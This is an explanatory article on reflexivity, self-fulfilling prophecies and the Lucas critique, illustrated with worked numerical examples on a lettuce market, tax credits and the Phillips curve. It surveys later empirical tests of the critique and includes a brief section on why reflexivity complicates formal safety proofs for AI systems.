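# Reflexivity and the Lucas critique as obstacles to formal models of social systems

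## How people inside a model can make it wrong

Reflexivity is a two-way influence between what people believe about a social system and how that system behaves. It makes markets, institutions and populations hard to model formally, because the people being modeled can learn of the model, its forecasts or a policy based on it, and then behave differently than the model assumed. Economists know this problem best as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the macroeconomist Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one government policy tend to shift when the policy changes, because people revise their plans in response. Sociologists, philosophers and computer scientists have described their own versions of the problem.

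A forecast that a bank will fail can affect whether it does, because depositors can read the forecast and act on it. Publishing a forecast of Mars's position, by contrast, does not change where Mars will be. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948), illustrates the problem with an invented bank that is flourishing in 1932 when a false rumour of insolvency spreads. Since no bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a better reason to withdraw. Within two days the withdrawals ruin the bank and make the rumour true.

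Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. It is hard to detect afterwards, because whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which a forecast changes behaviour in a way that makes the forecast fail. This is now more often called a self-defeating forecast.

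Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, points out that a depositor who leaves a sound bank loses little, while one who stays with a failing bank may lose everything, so it is rational for anyone in doubt to withdraw immediately. Biggs also distinguishes a self-fulfilling belief from one that was simply correct by asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. Millingville's bank would have survived if its depositors had not expected it to fail, so their belief was self-fulfilling. The same belief about a bank that has already lost its depositors' money is simply correct, because that bank will fail whatever they think.

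It is less certain how often real banks have failed the way Millingville's did. Merton cites an average of 635 American banks a year suspending operations in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929, but only 28 a year in the twelve years after the federal government began to insure deposits. Other banking laws took effect at the same time, so deposit insurance may not explain the whole drop, and a suspended bank may reopen, so not every suspension was a failure. Biggs reviews later statistical work that separates the two. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended and then reopened had looked no different beforehand from banks that never suspended, which suggests that runs did hit sound institutions. But there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 on which Merton's story draws, the banks that failed already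 differed in their finances from those that survived. Self-fulfilling runs do happen, but Merton's parable probably exaggerates how much of the damage they caused.

The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek legend in which an oracle's prophecy helps to bring itself about. In *Unended Quest*, Popper recalls that he once thought this effect separated the social from the natural sciences, but gave up the idea because expectations can help to produce what is expected in biology too, even in molecular biology. The financier George Soros, once Popper's student, still separates the two, arguing that only social systems contain thinking participants. The disagreement matters less to a model-builder than it seems to, because although an organism may act on expectations of its own, a cell does not change its behaviour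 in response to a biologist's published paper about it.

### A market that depends on its own forecast

In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, the economist John Muth (1961) used equations to analyse the market for a crop that nobody can store and that growers must plant well before they sell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crop is lettuce. At a price of *p* dollars a crate, buyers want 120 − 10*p* thousand crates. Growers who expect a price of *q* dollars harvest 5*q* thousand crates. The 120, the 10 and the 5 are parameters, numbers that the model-builder has to supply, usually by estimating them from data, before the equations give any answer.

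The price settles where buyers take the whole harvest, so 120 − 10*p* = 5*q*, which rearranges to

*p* = 12 − *q*/2.

This is the market's reaction function, which gives the actual outcome for each forecast that growers might believe. If they all expect 10 dollars, they harvest 50 thousand crates and the glut lowers the price to 7. If they all expect 4 dollars, they harvest only 20 thousand and the price rises to 10. The only forecast that comes true is 8 dollars, because growers who expect that price harvest 40 thousand crates, which sell for exactly 8 dollars. Eight dollars is therefore a fixed point of the function, meaning a value that the function returns unchanged. In a social model, a fixed point is a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it. Eight dollars is also the equilibrium price, which nothing within the model tends to disturb, since growers who expected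 8 dollars and received it have no reason to plant differently next year.

Muth explained why growers should expect 8 rather than 10 with the hypothesis of rational expectations, under which people's forecasts agree on average with the model's own prediction. Let *p* be the price and *q* the price growers expect, with all quantities measured as deviations from equilibrium. Buyers take −β*p* and growers produce γ*q* plus a random term for the weather, so the price is on average −(γ/β)*q*. Setting this equal to *q* leaves only *q* = 0 (as long as γ/β is not −1), which means that growers expect the equilibrium price. The economic argument is that a theorist who could forecast the price better than the growers could make money by growing lettuce or by selling them forecasts, and such opportunities should not last. Muth did not assume that growers solve equations or that they all agree. Individual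 errors may be large as long as they are not biased in the same direction.

If growers already expect what the best available theory predicts, then publishing that prediction should change very little, unless it rests on inside information. Muth draws this conclusion explicitly, and it holds in the lettuce market, where announcing 8 dollars to growers who already expect 8 dollars does not change the harvest. The conclusion is less reassuring for the bank. "The bank will survive" and "the bank will fail" are both fixed points, since each comes true if enough depositors believe it, and assuming that people forecast correctly does not determine which one they will believe.

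### Complexity, noise and chaos

Social systems are hard to predict for several reasons unrelated to reflexivity. They are complex. A city's traffic, for example, depends on many thousands of drivers, and no model follows them all. They are also noisy, because chance events affect them, such as a burst tyre that closes a lane. Some may be chaotic, which means that a tiny error in measuring the starting state grows until the forecast is worthless, even when the equations are exactly right. The weather has all three properties, whether or not anyone forecasts it.

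Comparing a secret forecast with a public one isolates reflexivity. If a forecaster seals a traffic forecast in an envelope until the day is over, any errors in it come from complexity, noise, chaos or bad modelling. If a navigation app sends the same forecast to every driver, and drivers jam a side street because the forecast showed it as clear, the additional error is reflexive. In the lettuce market, reflexivity alone causes the error. The market has two equations, no weather and no chaos, yet a forecast of 10 dollars will be wrong every time growers believe it. More data would not help, because the error does not average out.

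Soros also distinguishes reflexivity from fallibility, his term for people's always partial or biased understanding of a complicated world. Fallibility affects the study of nature as much as the study of society. Reflexivity also requires that the imperfect views change what they are about. "It is raining" is true or false regardless of what anyone believes, but saying "I love you" may change the feelings of the listener, whose reply may then change the feelings of the speaker.

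### Acts, rules and forecasts

People may react to a single act, to a policy rule they know or have worked out, or to a model and its forecasts. These reactions differ in how much they damage a model.

People can react to an act without making the model wrong, and often do. Suppose that the government, without warning, buys 10 thousand crates of lettuce after a harvest of 40 thousand. The price rises from 8 dollars to 9, and households buy 30 thousand crates instead of 40 thousand. The model's demand equation already describes how households respond to a higher price, so it predicts this correctly. Acts cause problems when people choose them based on the model's output. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of a prediction that someone will develop heart disease. The prediction influences the treatment, and the treatment changes the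 chance of the disease, even if the patient never sees the prediction. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. Using the model changes the data on which its users will judge it and may retrain it.

A policy rule specifies what a government, a firm or an AI system will do in each situation, and people can plan around it. Suppose lettuce growers have always expected last year's price to return. An analyst who doesn't know this will find that every harvest, in thousands of crates, equals five times last year's price in dollars. That is a reduced form, a relation fitted to past data without separating people's preferences from their expectations. It forecasts the next harvest very well as long as the growers keep their habit. Then the government promises to pay growers the difference whenever the market price is below 9 dollars. Growers now count on 9 dollars whatever last year's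 price was. They harvest 45 thousand crates, the market price falls to 7.50 dollars, and the government owes them 67,500 dollars. The analyst would have used the fitted relation to predict a steady harvest of 40 thousand crates, a price of 8 dollars and a bill of 40,000 dollars.

After the promise, growers still harvest five thousand more crates for each extra dollar they expect to receive, because that response depends on the cost of land and labour, which the promise did not change. Economists call such a number a structural parameter, meaning that it is supposed to remain the same when the policy rule changes. The five in the analyst's relation looked identical, but it combined the growers' costs with their habit of forecasting, which changed under the new policy. The same problem can arise when growers forecast well. Muth showed that when disturbances to supply are permanent, the best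 possible forecast is a weighted average of past prices. An analyst could estimate those weights accurately and still find that they no longer held after the policy changed.

Forecasting under the old policy and evaluating a new one are therefore separate tasks, and Lucas insisted that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can evaluate policy. Forecasters in the 1970s kept their models accurate by adjusting the constant in an equation after a run of errors in the same direction. Lucas thought this sensible, but these adjustments don't show what an untried policy would do. The difficulty arises because people notice the change in policy. In Estrella and Fuhrer's (1999) account of the theory, when the pattern of policy shifts in a way that people can observe, their forecasts of future policy should shift with it.

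Rules that people know about cause other problems besides the Lucas critique. Once the growers have planted, the government may be tempted to break its promise, and growers who foresee this will not believe it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. If the government paid for each acre planted, growers might plant more acres and tend them less. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once someone makes it a target.

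People can react to a forecast even when policy does not change. If the agriculture ministry predicts a price of 10 dollars and growers believe it, the price will be 7. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, concluded in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible, because public predictions can defeat themselves in this way. But his conclusion does not follow in every case, since a forecast of 8 dollars, the fixed point, would come true if growers believed it. Perdomo proves a much more general result in favour of accurate forecasting. Expectations also affect outcomes when a warning about an epidemic persuades people to stay at home, when traders adopt a financial theory and so move prices towards it, and when depositors run on a bank. Forecasts have this effect only if people hear them and act on them. The political scientist Ian Budge argued in 1973 that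 most voters know too little for predictions about politics to alter their behaviour much. *The Scientific Status of Political Science* (1974) objects that the problem remains for any population that becomes better informed.

### Why this matters for safety proofs

Some researchers in AI safety hope to prove mathematically that a system's effects will stay within stated limits. Such a proof needs a premise about how the system's surroundings respond to it, and if those surroundings include people, the premise has to model them. Suppose an AI system runs the lettuce scheme, and its designers prove that it will never spend more than 50,000 dollars a year in ordinary weather. If their premise is the fitted relation, the system will spend 67,500 dollars even if the proof is valid, because the growers know about the guarantee and the fitted relation describes growers who do not. If the designers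 used the structural relation instead, the proof would account for the larger harvest, but it would still assume that the growers believe the promise.

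## The Lucas critique: why a new policy shifts the estimated model

The analyst's fitted lettuce relation failed because one of its numbers combined the growers' costs with the way they forecast. Lucas argued that the large economic models of the early 1970s had the same fault. Many of these models descended from one that Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger published in 1955, and economists used them to compare policies before a government adopted them. The models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted more inflation, which contradicted economic theory. Lucas concluded that the method of comparing policies was at fault, though some economists hoped that better statistics would remove the conflict.

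### The premise that behaviour stays fixed

Lucas wrote the models he was attacking as a single equation:

*y*(t+1) = *F*(*y*(t), *x*(t), *θ*, *e*(t)).

Here *y*(t) is the state of the economy in period t, including output, prices and employment. The term *x*(t) represents outside forces acting on the economy, such as tax rates and the money supply, and *e*(t) is a random shock. The function *F* and the parameters *θ* describe how households and firms respond. Econometricians choose a form for *F* and estimate *θ* from past data. To evaluate a policy, they set the future values of *x* to those the policy implies and use the equation to predict *y*.

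This works only if *θ* stays the same whichever *x* the government chooses, and Lucas saw no reason why it should. *F* and *θ* summarise decisions, such as how much a household saves or how many machines a firm buys, and people make those decisions with the future in mind. A household cannot choose the best savings plan without some view of how its income will behave, and that view depends on what it expects the government to do. Anyone who changes the policy rule but keeps *θ* fixed is therefore assuming that people will go on expecting the old policy.

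Conversable Economist's *The Lucas Critique* (2012) gives a simple example. Suppose an economist has measured how much borrowing rises when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cuts interest rates. If everyone comes to expect a cut whenever the economy slows, people may stop borrowing at the first sign of a slowdown and wait for cheaper loans. This could cause the recession the Fed wanted to prevent. The economist could not predict this from the measurement, because it was made when people did not expect the cuts.

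Lucas proposed a pair of equations instead:

*x*(t) = *G*(*y*(t), *λ*, *η*(t)),

*y*(t+1) = *F*(*y*(t), *x*(t), *θ*(*λ*), *e*(t)).

*G* is the policy rule, and *λ* is the set of numbers that define it, such as how far the central bank raises interest rates for each extra point of inflation. *η* represents random departures from the rule. *θ*(*λ*) means that people's behaviour depends on the rule. A change in *λ* alters both the path of *x* and how people respond to any given *x*, but a conventional simulation includes only the new path.

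### A permanent supplement to income

Lucas worked out what this does to forecasts of consumption, investment and inflation. For consumption he used Milton Friedman's theory that households spend a fixed fraction *k* of their permanent income, the constant yearly income that would be worth as much to them as the income they actually expect. Households therefore have to forecast their income. If it is subject to both lasting changes and one-year fluctuations, the best forecast is again one of Muth's weighted averages, in which each past year counts *m* times as much as the year after it. *m* lies between 0 and 1, and is closer to 1 when more of the variation is temporary. An econometrician who fits consumption to current and past income will find these weights and predict the household well, even without knowing the theory.

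Now let the government announce a permanent supplement of *x* dollars a year. A household that believes the announcement raises its spending by *kx* immediately. But the fitted equation treats the supplement like any other rise in income, which might turn out to be temporary. In the *n*th year of the policy it gives an increase of only

*kx*(1 − *βmⁿ*),

where *β* is the value to the household today of a dollar due in a year's time. Take the invented values *k* = 0.9, *β* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.6, with a supplement of 1,000 dollars. Spending rises by 900 dollars at once, while the econometrician predicts 387 dollars in the first year, 592 in the second and 715 in the third.

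These predictions get closer to the truth over time, but Lucas also considered a supplement that grows at a steady rate, for which waiting does not remove the error. If the supplement grows by 3 percent a year and the other numbers stay the same, a household that knows the plan spends about 2.09 dollars for every dollar it currently receives from the scheme, because it expects larger payments later. The econometrician's prediction levels off at about 0.86 dollars.

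Lucas quotes the economist Franklin Fisher's objection that even if a government cannot fool all the people all the time, it may fool them some of the time. Lucas agreed, but the fitted equation is still unreliable in that case. When a government misleads households about its plans, nobody knows how they will revise their forecasts, and there is no reason to think they will use the old weights.

### A tax credit that comes and goes

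An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of new equipment. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such credits, in work Lucas considered the best of its kind. They assumed firms would regard every tax change as permanent. That assumption is awkward for a credit intended to fight recessions, since a temporary credit gives firms a reason to buy now rather than later.

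How much this matters depends on what it costs a firm to use a machine for a year. Lucas took two figures from Hall and Jorgenson, a cost of capital of *r* = 0.14 and a depreciation rate of *δ* = 0.15. Suppose that a new machine costs 100 dollars and that the credit is 10 percent. (We can ignore the tax on profits, which cancels out of the comparison.) If there is never any credit, the machine costs the firm 114 dollars in next year's money, and after a year the remaining 85 percent of it is worth 85 dollars. The year's use has cost 29 dollars. With a permanent credit, the machine costs 90 dollars, or 102.60 in next year's money, but what remains after a year is worth only 76.50, because buyers can get a new one for 90. The year's use costs 26.10 dollars, so the credit saves the firm 2.90.

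Now suppose the credit is available in alternate years. A firm that buys while the credit is on pays 90 dollars, and a year later its machine is worth 85 percent of the 100 dollars that a new one then costs. Its cost for the year is 102.60 − 85 = 17.60 dollars. A firm that buys while the credit is off pays the full 100, and its machine is worth only 76.50 when the credit returns, so its cost is 37.50. Buying while the credit is on therefore saves a firm 19.90 dollars. In Lucas's model, the amount of capital firms want rises in proportion to this saving, so the credit has about seven times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method would give it.

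For the general case, let *a* be the chance that a credit now off will be on next year, and *s* the chance that a credit now on will stay on. The ratio of the true effect to the conventional forecast is

[1 + *r* + (*a* − *s*)(1 − *δ*)] / (*r* + *δ*).

Lucas thought a more realistic credit would be off for five years on average and then on for one. That makes *a* equal to 1/5 and *s* equal to 0, and the ratio is 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5.

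| Credit policy | Year's cost with credit off | Year's cost with credit on | Saving from switching it on | Ratio to conventional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, then permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years, on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
| On in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

Lucas offered these figures only as orders of magnitude. They assume that firms adjust their capital fully within a year, and he expected realistic delays to bring the 4.5 down somewhat. He did not try to correct the estimates for the actual credit of 1962, because the policy was new and he would have needed to know what rule companies thought the government was following. In this example, the conventional method makes the policy look several times weaker than it is, even though economists often associate the critique with the view that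 government policy achieves little.

### A trade-off that disappears when used

The Phillips curve is the observed tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. In Lucas's model it arises from a confusion. Sellers work in many separate markets, and each can see the price in its own market but not the general level of prices. A seller whose price goes up cannot tell whether demand has moved towards its market, which would make it worth producing more, or whether all prices are rising, which would not. It makes a guess somewhere in between and produces a little more. For the economy as a whole,

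output above normal = *h* × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *h* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent for many years, so people expect 2 percent. In years when inflation is 4 percent, output is 1 percent above normal. An econometrician will find a stable relation and may advise the government that 6 percent inflation would keep output 2 percent above normal permanently. If the government follows this advice, output returns to normal once people learn to expect 6 percent, but inflation stays at 6 percent. The econometrician estimated the slope correctly, but the constant in the fitted equation depended on people expecting 2 percent inflation.

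The slope can change too. It equals *g* × *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²), where *g* measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own relative price has risen. *τ*² is the variance of prices between markets, and *σ*² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If policy becomes more erratic, *σ*² rises, and sellers rightly attribute more of any price rise to general inflation. With *g* = 1 and equal variances, the slope is 0.5. If *σ*² then triples, the slope falls to 0.25.

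Economists had been testing for a permanent trade-off by adding up the fitted coefficients on current and past inflation and taking a nonzero sum as a sign that one existed. Lucas showed that the sum could differ from zero even when no government could exploit the relation. If a fraction *ρ* of each year's inflation carries over into the next, the coefficients are *h* and −*hρ*, which add up to *h*(1 − *ρ*) rather than zero. Thomas Sargent had found the same flaw in a 1971 paper, as he told Evans and Honkapohja (2005) in *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent*.

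The models of the late 1960s implied that the United States could combine 4 percent unemployment with 4 percent inflation. Policy in the 1970s was inflationary on average, but unemployment reached its highest level since the 1930s. Lucas and Sargent called this "econometric failure on a grand scale" in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*. Oil prices also jumped in that decade, however, so the record alone cannot show how much of the failure was due to changing expectations.

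The economist David Glasner, in Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, objects that the example is too special to support a general conclusion. The model has only one good, and the only thing that can go wrong is that sellers misjudge the price level. Glasner compares generalizing from it to drawing an equilateral triangle and concluding that all triangles have equal sides. The objection is fair against the conclusion that inflation can never have a lasting effect on output. But a single example is enough to show that a stable fitted curve may be useless as a guide to policy.

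### Why good forecasts are not evidence

If *θ* were fixed, accurate forecasts would be a good reason to trust policy simulations. Errors in both would come from the shocks *e*(t), so a model with small forecast errors would also have small simulation errors. Lucas noticed that forecasters did not behave as though *θ* were fixed. They kept re-estimating their equations and rarely checked them against the years from 1929 to 1946, although such extreme years would be especially informative if *θ* were fixed.

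Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had suggested that *θ* drifts, taking a small random step each period. Forecasts based on this assumption give most weight to recent data, and they did well over short horizons. But the steps accumulate over long horizons. If the typical step is 0.01 a quarter, the typical change after a hundred quarters is 0.1, and it keeps growing without limit. A model could therefore forecast the next quarter very well and still be useless for predicting the long-run effects of a policy.

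Lucas and Sargent reach the same conclusion with a different argument. To forecast under an unchanged policy, an econometrician needs only the reduced form and a description of how the policy variables usually move. But infinitely many sets of structural parameters can produce the same reduced form, so a good fit to past data cannot show which set is right, even though the sets may imply different effects for a new policy.

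Lucas called it "both false and misleading" to hope that simulations are roughly right for the first few quarters, while people are slow to adjust. If a government imposes an income-tax surcharge and says it is temporary, households that believe this will largely maintain their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps immediately. Even where people do adjust slowly, the later errors still matter. Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation under way when Lucas wrote, but not the later shift in the curve that the inflation caused.

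### What Lucas did not claim

The critique still allows some policies to be evaluated. Lucas thought there was "every reason to believe" that economists could make good quantitative assessments of tax rules designed to counter recessions, as long as the rules were stable and people understood them. In that case econometricians can hope to estimate *θ*(*λ*) from past data. People need not work out instantly what the government is doing, but they must see the policy in roughly the same way as the economist predicting their behaviour. This is why Lucas wrote that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He thought no model, then or later, could evaluate a series of unannounced decisions that followed no pattern.

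Lucas also did not claim to have shown that fixed rules produce better results than officials using their judgement. He allowed that officials might do better, but said nobody could demonstrate it from data. In *Monetary Policy Models*, the econometrician Christopher Sims recalls that many economists went further. They took the critique to mean that they had nothing useful to say about a central bank's monthly decisions and should study only the choice of rules.

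Sims thought this was a mistake, because real governments seldom change their rules and spend most of their time deciding what to do next. In *Are forecasting models usable for policy analysis?* he argues that forecasting models are usable if the economist adds assumptions about what causes what and is open about how uncertain those assumptions are. His Nobel lecture, *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects*, identifies a difficulty that also affects Lucas's approach. A model that includes the government's behaviour has to assign probabilities to its decisions, yet economists use the model to advise the government on changing those decisions. If people had thought a change of rule was possible, they would have allowed for it in their plans before it happened.

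Lucas also claimed little originality. He wrote that most of the argument was already implicit in work by Frank Knight, Friedman and Muth, and that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen had anticipated his criticisms. Sergi, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, traces the criticism further back, to 1938, when Ragnar Frisch complained that the parameters in Tinbergen's model for the League of Nations would not hold after a change of policy. Sergi credits Lucas with a new diagnosis in 1976, that the equations were unstable because nobody had derived them from the decisions of individuals who look ahead.

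### What the paper demands of a model

By 2012 Lucas felt that the phrase "Lucas critique" had a life of its own, and in an interview that Conversable Economist quotes, he compared it to the cross that people hold up against vampires. Economists disagree about what the paper asks of them, and Sergi traces the disagreement to the early 1980s. Some read it as a demand for invariance, meaning that the numbers a modeller treats as fixed must stay fixed when policy changes, and that only data can show whether they do. Others read it as a demand for microfoundations, which means deriving each equation from the choices of individuals with given preferences and technology, and they assume that a model built this way will be stable. Finn Kydland and Prescott took that view in 1982. Their business cycle model contained no government policy, but they held that economists could use it to evaluate policy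 rules because its parameters described only preferences and technology.

The 1976 paper gives some support to both readings. Its conclusion presents the argument as a syllogism: models consist of people's decision rules, decision rules change with policy, and so models change with policy. According to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, the Keynesian economists whose models Lucas was attacking mostly accepted the principle but doubted its importance. Franco Modigliani said he objected to its applications. Edmond Malinvaud thought that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly, and that Lucas's small models had shown only that the problem was possible.

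They had a point, since the syllogism does not establish how much a model will change, and a model that changes only slightly may still be good enough to use. Lucas disagreed, maintaining in a 1981 letter that Sergi cites that his three examples were empirical evidence. That is hard to accept for the tax credit example, because the interest and depreciation rates came from data but Lucas chose the probabilities of the credit being introduced and withdrawn.

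Lucas agreed with the Keynesians that evidence should settle whether a model is structural. Lucas and Sargent call this "an empirical, not a theoretical" question, and Lucas repeated in 1981 that modellers had to defend the assumption of invariance with evidence. Economists who follow the microfoundations reading therefore take on trust an invariance that Lucas thought they should check.

Sargent offered a third reading when he told Evans and Honkapohja that the heart of the critique was its cross-equation restrictions, meaning links between the numbers in one equation and those in another. In the consumption example, *m* depends on how income fluctuates, and it also appears in the equation for spending. An econometrician who estimates the two equations together can therefore calculate how spending will change when the government alters the pattern of income. Sargent also pointed out that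 the paper doesn't explain the evidence it begins with, which is that the coefficients in Keynesian models kept drifting. Each of Lucas's examples has a fixed structure, so data from them would show no drift even if someone fitted the wrong model. The drift may have had other causes, such as technological change, which Lucas mentioned.

The new classical economists who followed Lucas built models in which markets clear and people have rational expectations. Critics soon said that the Lucas critique applied to these models too. Sergi describes a dilemma that Beth Ingram and Eric Leeper posed in 1990 for anyone who uses parameters from Kydland and Prescott's model to evaluate policy. If policy does not affect private decisions, there is nothing to evaluate. If it does, the parameters must already reflect the policy in force when the data were collected, and they will change when policy changes.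 Glasner objects in *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (Uneasy Money) that economists assume the economy is in equilibrium when they estimate such parameters. If the economy was closer to equilibrium during the years they studied than it is when they make their forecast, the forecast will be wrong.

Central banks now use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which combine new classical methods with prices that are slow to adjust. In many of these models, a firm has the same chance of being able to change its prices in every period. Sergi reports the complaint that this chance does not come from any decision by the firm. A firm facing rapid inflation would presumably change its prices more often, so a parameter the model treats as structural would depend on monetary policy.

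The estimate of five thousand extra crates of lettuce per dollar could fail for a similar reason. If the government's promise held for twenty years, growers might use their guaranteed income to buy land and machinery, and each extra dollar would then add a different number of crates.

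## Evidence on the Lucas critique and attempts to build models that survive it

Lucas and Sargent held that only evidence could settle whether a model is structural. By the mid-1990s, most of the published evidence went against the critique. For *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper, and found virtually none with data that supported the critique. They also recorded whether each article engaged with the argument, mentioned it in passing or took it for granted, according to *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015). The economist Stanley Fischer remarked in 1996 that econometricians routinely acknowledged the critique, claiming either that it did not apply to their work or that they had dealt with it.

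### Looking for two breaks

Suppose a government subsidises machinery, and firms invest one extra dollar for each extra dollar of subsidy they expect from now on. If half of any unusual subsidy carries over into the following year, an extra dollar today leads firms to expect another 50 cents next year, 25 cents the year after, and so on, for a total of 2 dollars. An econometrician will find that investment rises by 2 dollars for each extra dollar of subsidy. If the government then changes its rule so that 80 percent carries over, firms expect a total of 5 dollars, and the fitted coefficient should rise from 2 to 5. In general, the coefficient is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the fraction that carries over.

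The usual test looks for a break in the policy rule and a matching break in the equation fitted to people's behaviour. If the rule changed but the equation did not, econometricians call the policy variable super-exogenous and conclude that the critique does not apply to that relation. The test is less informative if the rule never changed, because people had nothing to react to, or if both changed, because something else may have altered people's behaviour. Ericsson and Irons applied the test to the demand for money in Britain (how much money people choose to hold) and concluded that the critique did not apply there. They cited numerous studies of other relations with the same result.

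But the test is only useful if it can find a break that really happened. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this in an artificial economy where the critique was true by construction. Households and firms had rational expectations, and the central bank set money supply growth by rules estimated from the Federal Reserve's record under chairmen Arthur Burns, Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan. Changing the rule clearly changed how the economy behaved. Lindé switched rules halfway through each simulated history and ran the test on the results.

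The test often missed the change in behaviour. When Volcker's rule replaced Burns's, the test wrongly found the relation between consumption and income to be stable in 94 percent of the 100-year histories in which it had detected the new rule. With 200 years of data, the figure was still 83 percent. Other switches were easier to detect, and the test missed a change from Burns's rule to Greenspan's in only 9 percent of the 100-year histories. Economists rarely have even 100 years of comparable data, so the many studies that found no break are weak evidence that people ignored the change in policy.

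### Why fitted equations barely move

Several economists had found that the Federal Reserve's policy rule changed around 1980. John Taylor, for example, estimated that the Fed raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation from 1960 to 1979, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997. Yet simple equations that predict output and inflation from their own past values often looked stable across the whole period. This was a second puzzle, because those equations should have broken down if the critique mattered in practice.

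Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated an economy of forward-looking people in which the Fed's rule changed about as much as it had in reality. For each pair of old and new rules, he generated 5,000 histories, each with 30 years under the old rule and 30 under the new one. He fitted simple equations to each history and applied a Chow test, which checks whether an equation's coefficients differ before and after a given date. He set the test to raise a false alarm in 5 percent of cases. Across the various rules and degrees of foresight, it typically detected a break in about 6 percent of histories, and never in more than 15.8 percent. Detection was this rare even though the test used the exact date of the change and people in the model understood the new rule at once, both of which favoured detection.

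A weak test is only part of the explanation, because the coefficients themselves hardly changed. In a simplified version of the model with moderately forward-looking people, the effect of last period's interest rate on output is

−0.05 / (0.905 + 0.05*g*),

where *g* is how many points the central bank adds to the interest rate for each percent that output is above normal. If the bank doubles *g* from 0.5 to 1, the coefficient moves only from −0.0538 to −0.0524. Output responds so weakly to interest rates in this model that the policy rule has little influence on the equation. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the test found the break in up to 45 percent of histories.

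Rudebusch's explanation was that fitted equations are insensitive to policy shifts of the size seen historically, not that those shifts were unimportant. Larger shifts may have more effect. If the central bank in the simplified model set *g* at 10, the coefficient would be −0.036, about a third weaker than at 0.5. Rudebusch therefore warned against using such equations to evaluate rules outside historical experience. A very unusual policy might also make people pay more attention to the central bank, which the formula does not allow for.

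Other simulations were less reassuring. In *Monetary Policy Analysis in Backward-Looking Models*, Lindé found that a typical backward-looking model changed considerably when the policy rule changed. Rudebusch had objected to Lindé's earlier study because its artificial economy reproduced real fluctuations poorly and its central bank controlled the money supply rather than the interest rate. The later study has a similar design, so the objection also applies to it to some extent.

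Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified a more serious problem with the reassuring results. When a central bank raises interest rates by less than the rise in inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, and in many models rational expectations then no longer determine a single outcome. The Fed's estimated rule before 1979 was this weak, but Rudebusch's method needed a stable economy, so he had raised the response to inflation from 0.81 to 1.1. Lubik and Surico simulated a switch from a weak rule to a strong one. The switch changed the coefficients and also made output and inflation much less erratic, with the typical error in the inflation equation falling from 1.55 points to 0.65. The standard Chow test assumes that the typical error stays the same. Correcting for the change raised the chance of finding a break from 9 percent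 to 45 percent in the inflation equation and from 3 percent to 17 percent in the output equation.

They then applied both versions of the test to American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test detected no break in output or inflation, while the corrected one detected breaks in both, as well as in the Fed's rule. They dated the break in the rule to 1980, in inflation to 1981 and in output to 1983, the order one would expect if people were reacting to the policy. Milder shocks might also have made the economy calmer at about that time. But in the simulations, milder shocks did not reproduce another change in the American data, where bursts of inflation died away faster.

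The kind of policy change matters as well as its size. When Lubik and Surico simulated a switch between two rules that were both strong enough to determine inflation, even the corrected test found a break in the inflation equation only 23 percent of the time. The critique therefore seems to matter little for ordinary adjustments and much more when a government adopts a fundamentally different kind of policy.

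### Whether deeper parameters stay fixed

The most popular remedy is to build models from preferences and technology, assuming that policy does not change them. But some models developed in response to Lucas have failed stability tests that simple equations passed. Rudebusch lists three such models, including an equation for business investment derived by assuming that firms plan optimally, and a very forward-looking model of the whole economy that Estrella and Fuhrer tested.

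In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez estimated a DSGE model of the United States in which parameters could drift over time and households and firms knew this. They found that the parameters for how often firms reset prices and households reset wages drifted over time and moved with inflation. This supports the criticism that a firm's chance of changing its prices, which many DSGE models treat as fixed, depends on monetary policy.

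Parameters can also drift even when no individual's preferences change. Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide simulated households that differed in wealth and productivity and could not fully insure themselves against bad luck. They fitted a standard model with one representative household to the aggregate data from this simulation. The model's preference and technology parameters changed whenever fiscal policy did, and the resulting errors in predicting the effects of policy were large compared with the model's own margin of error. Sergi counts their work among several recent papers that conclude DSGE models are vulnerable to the critique.

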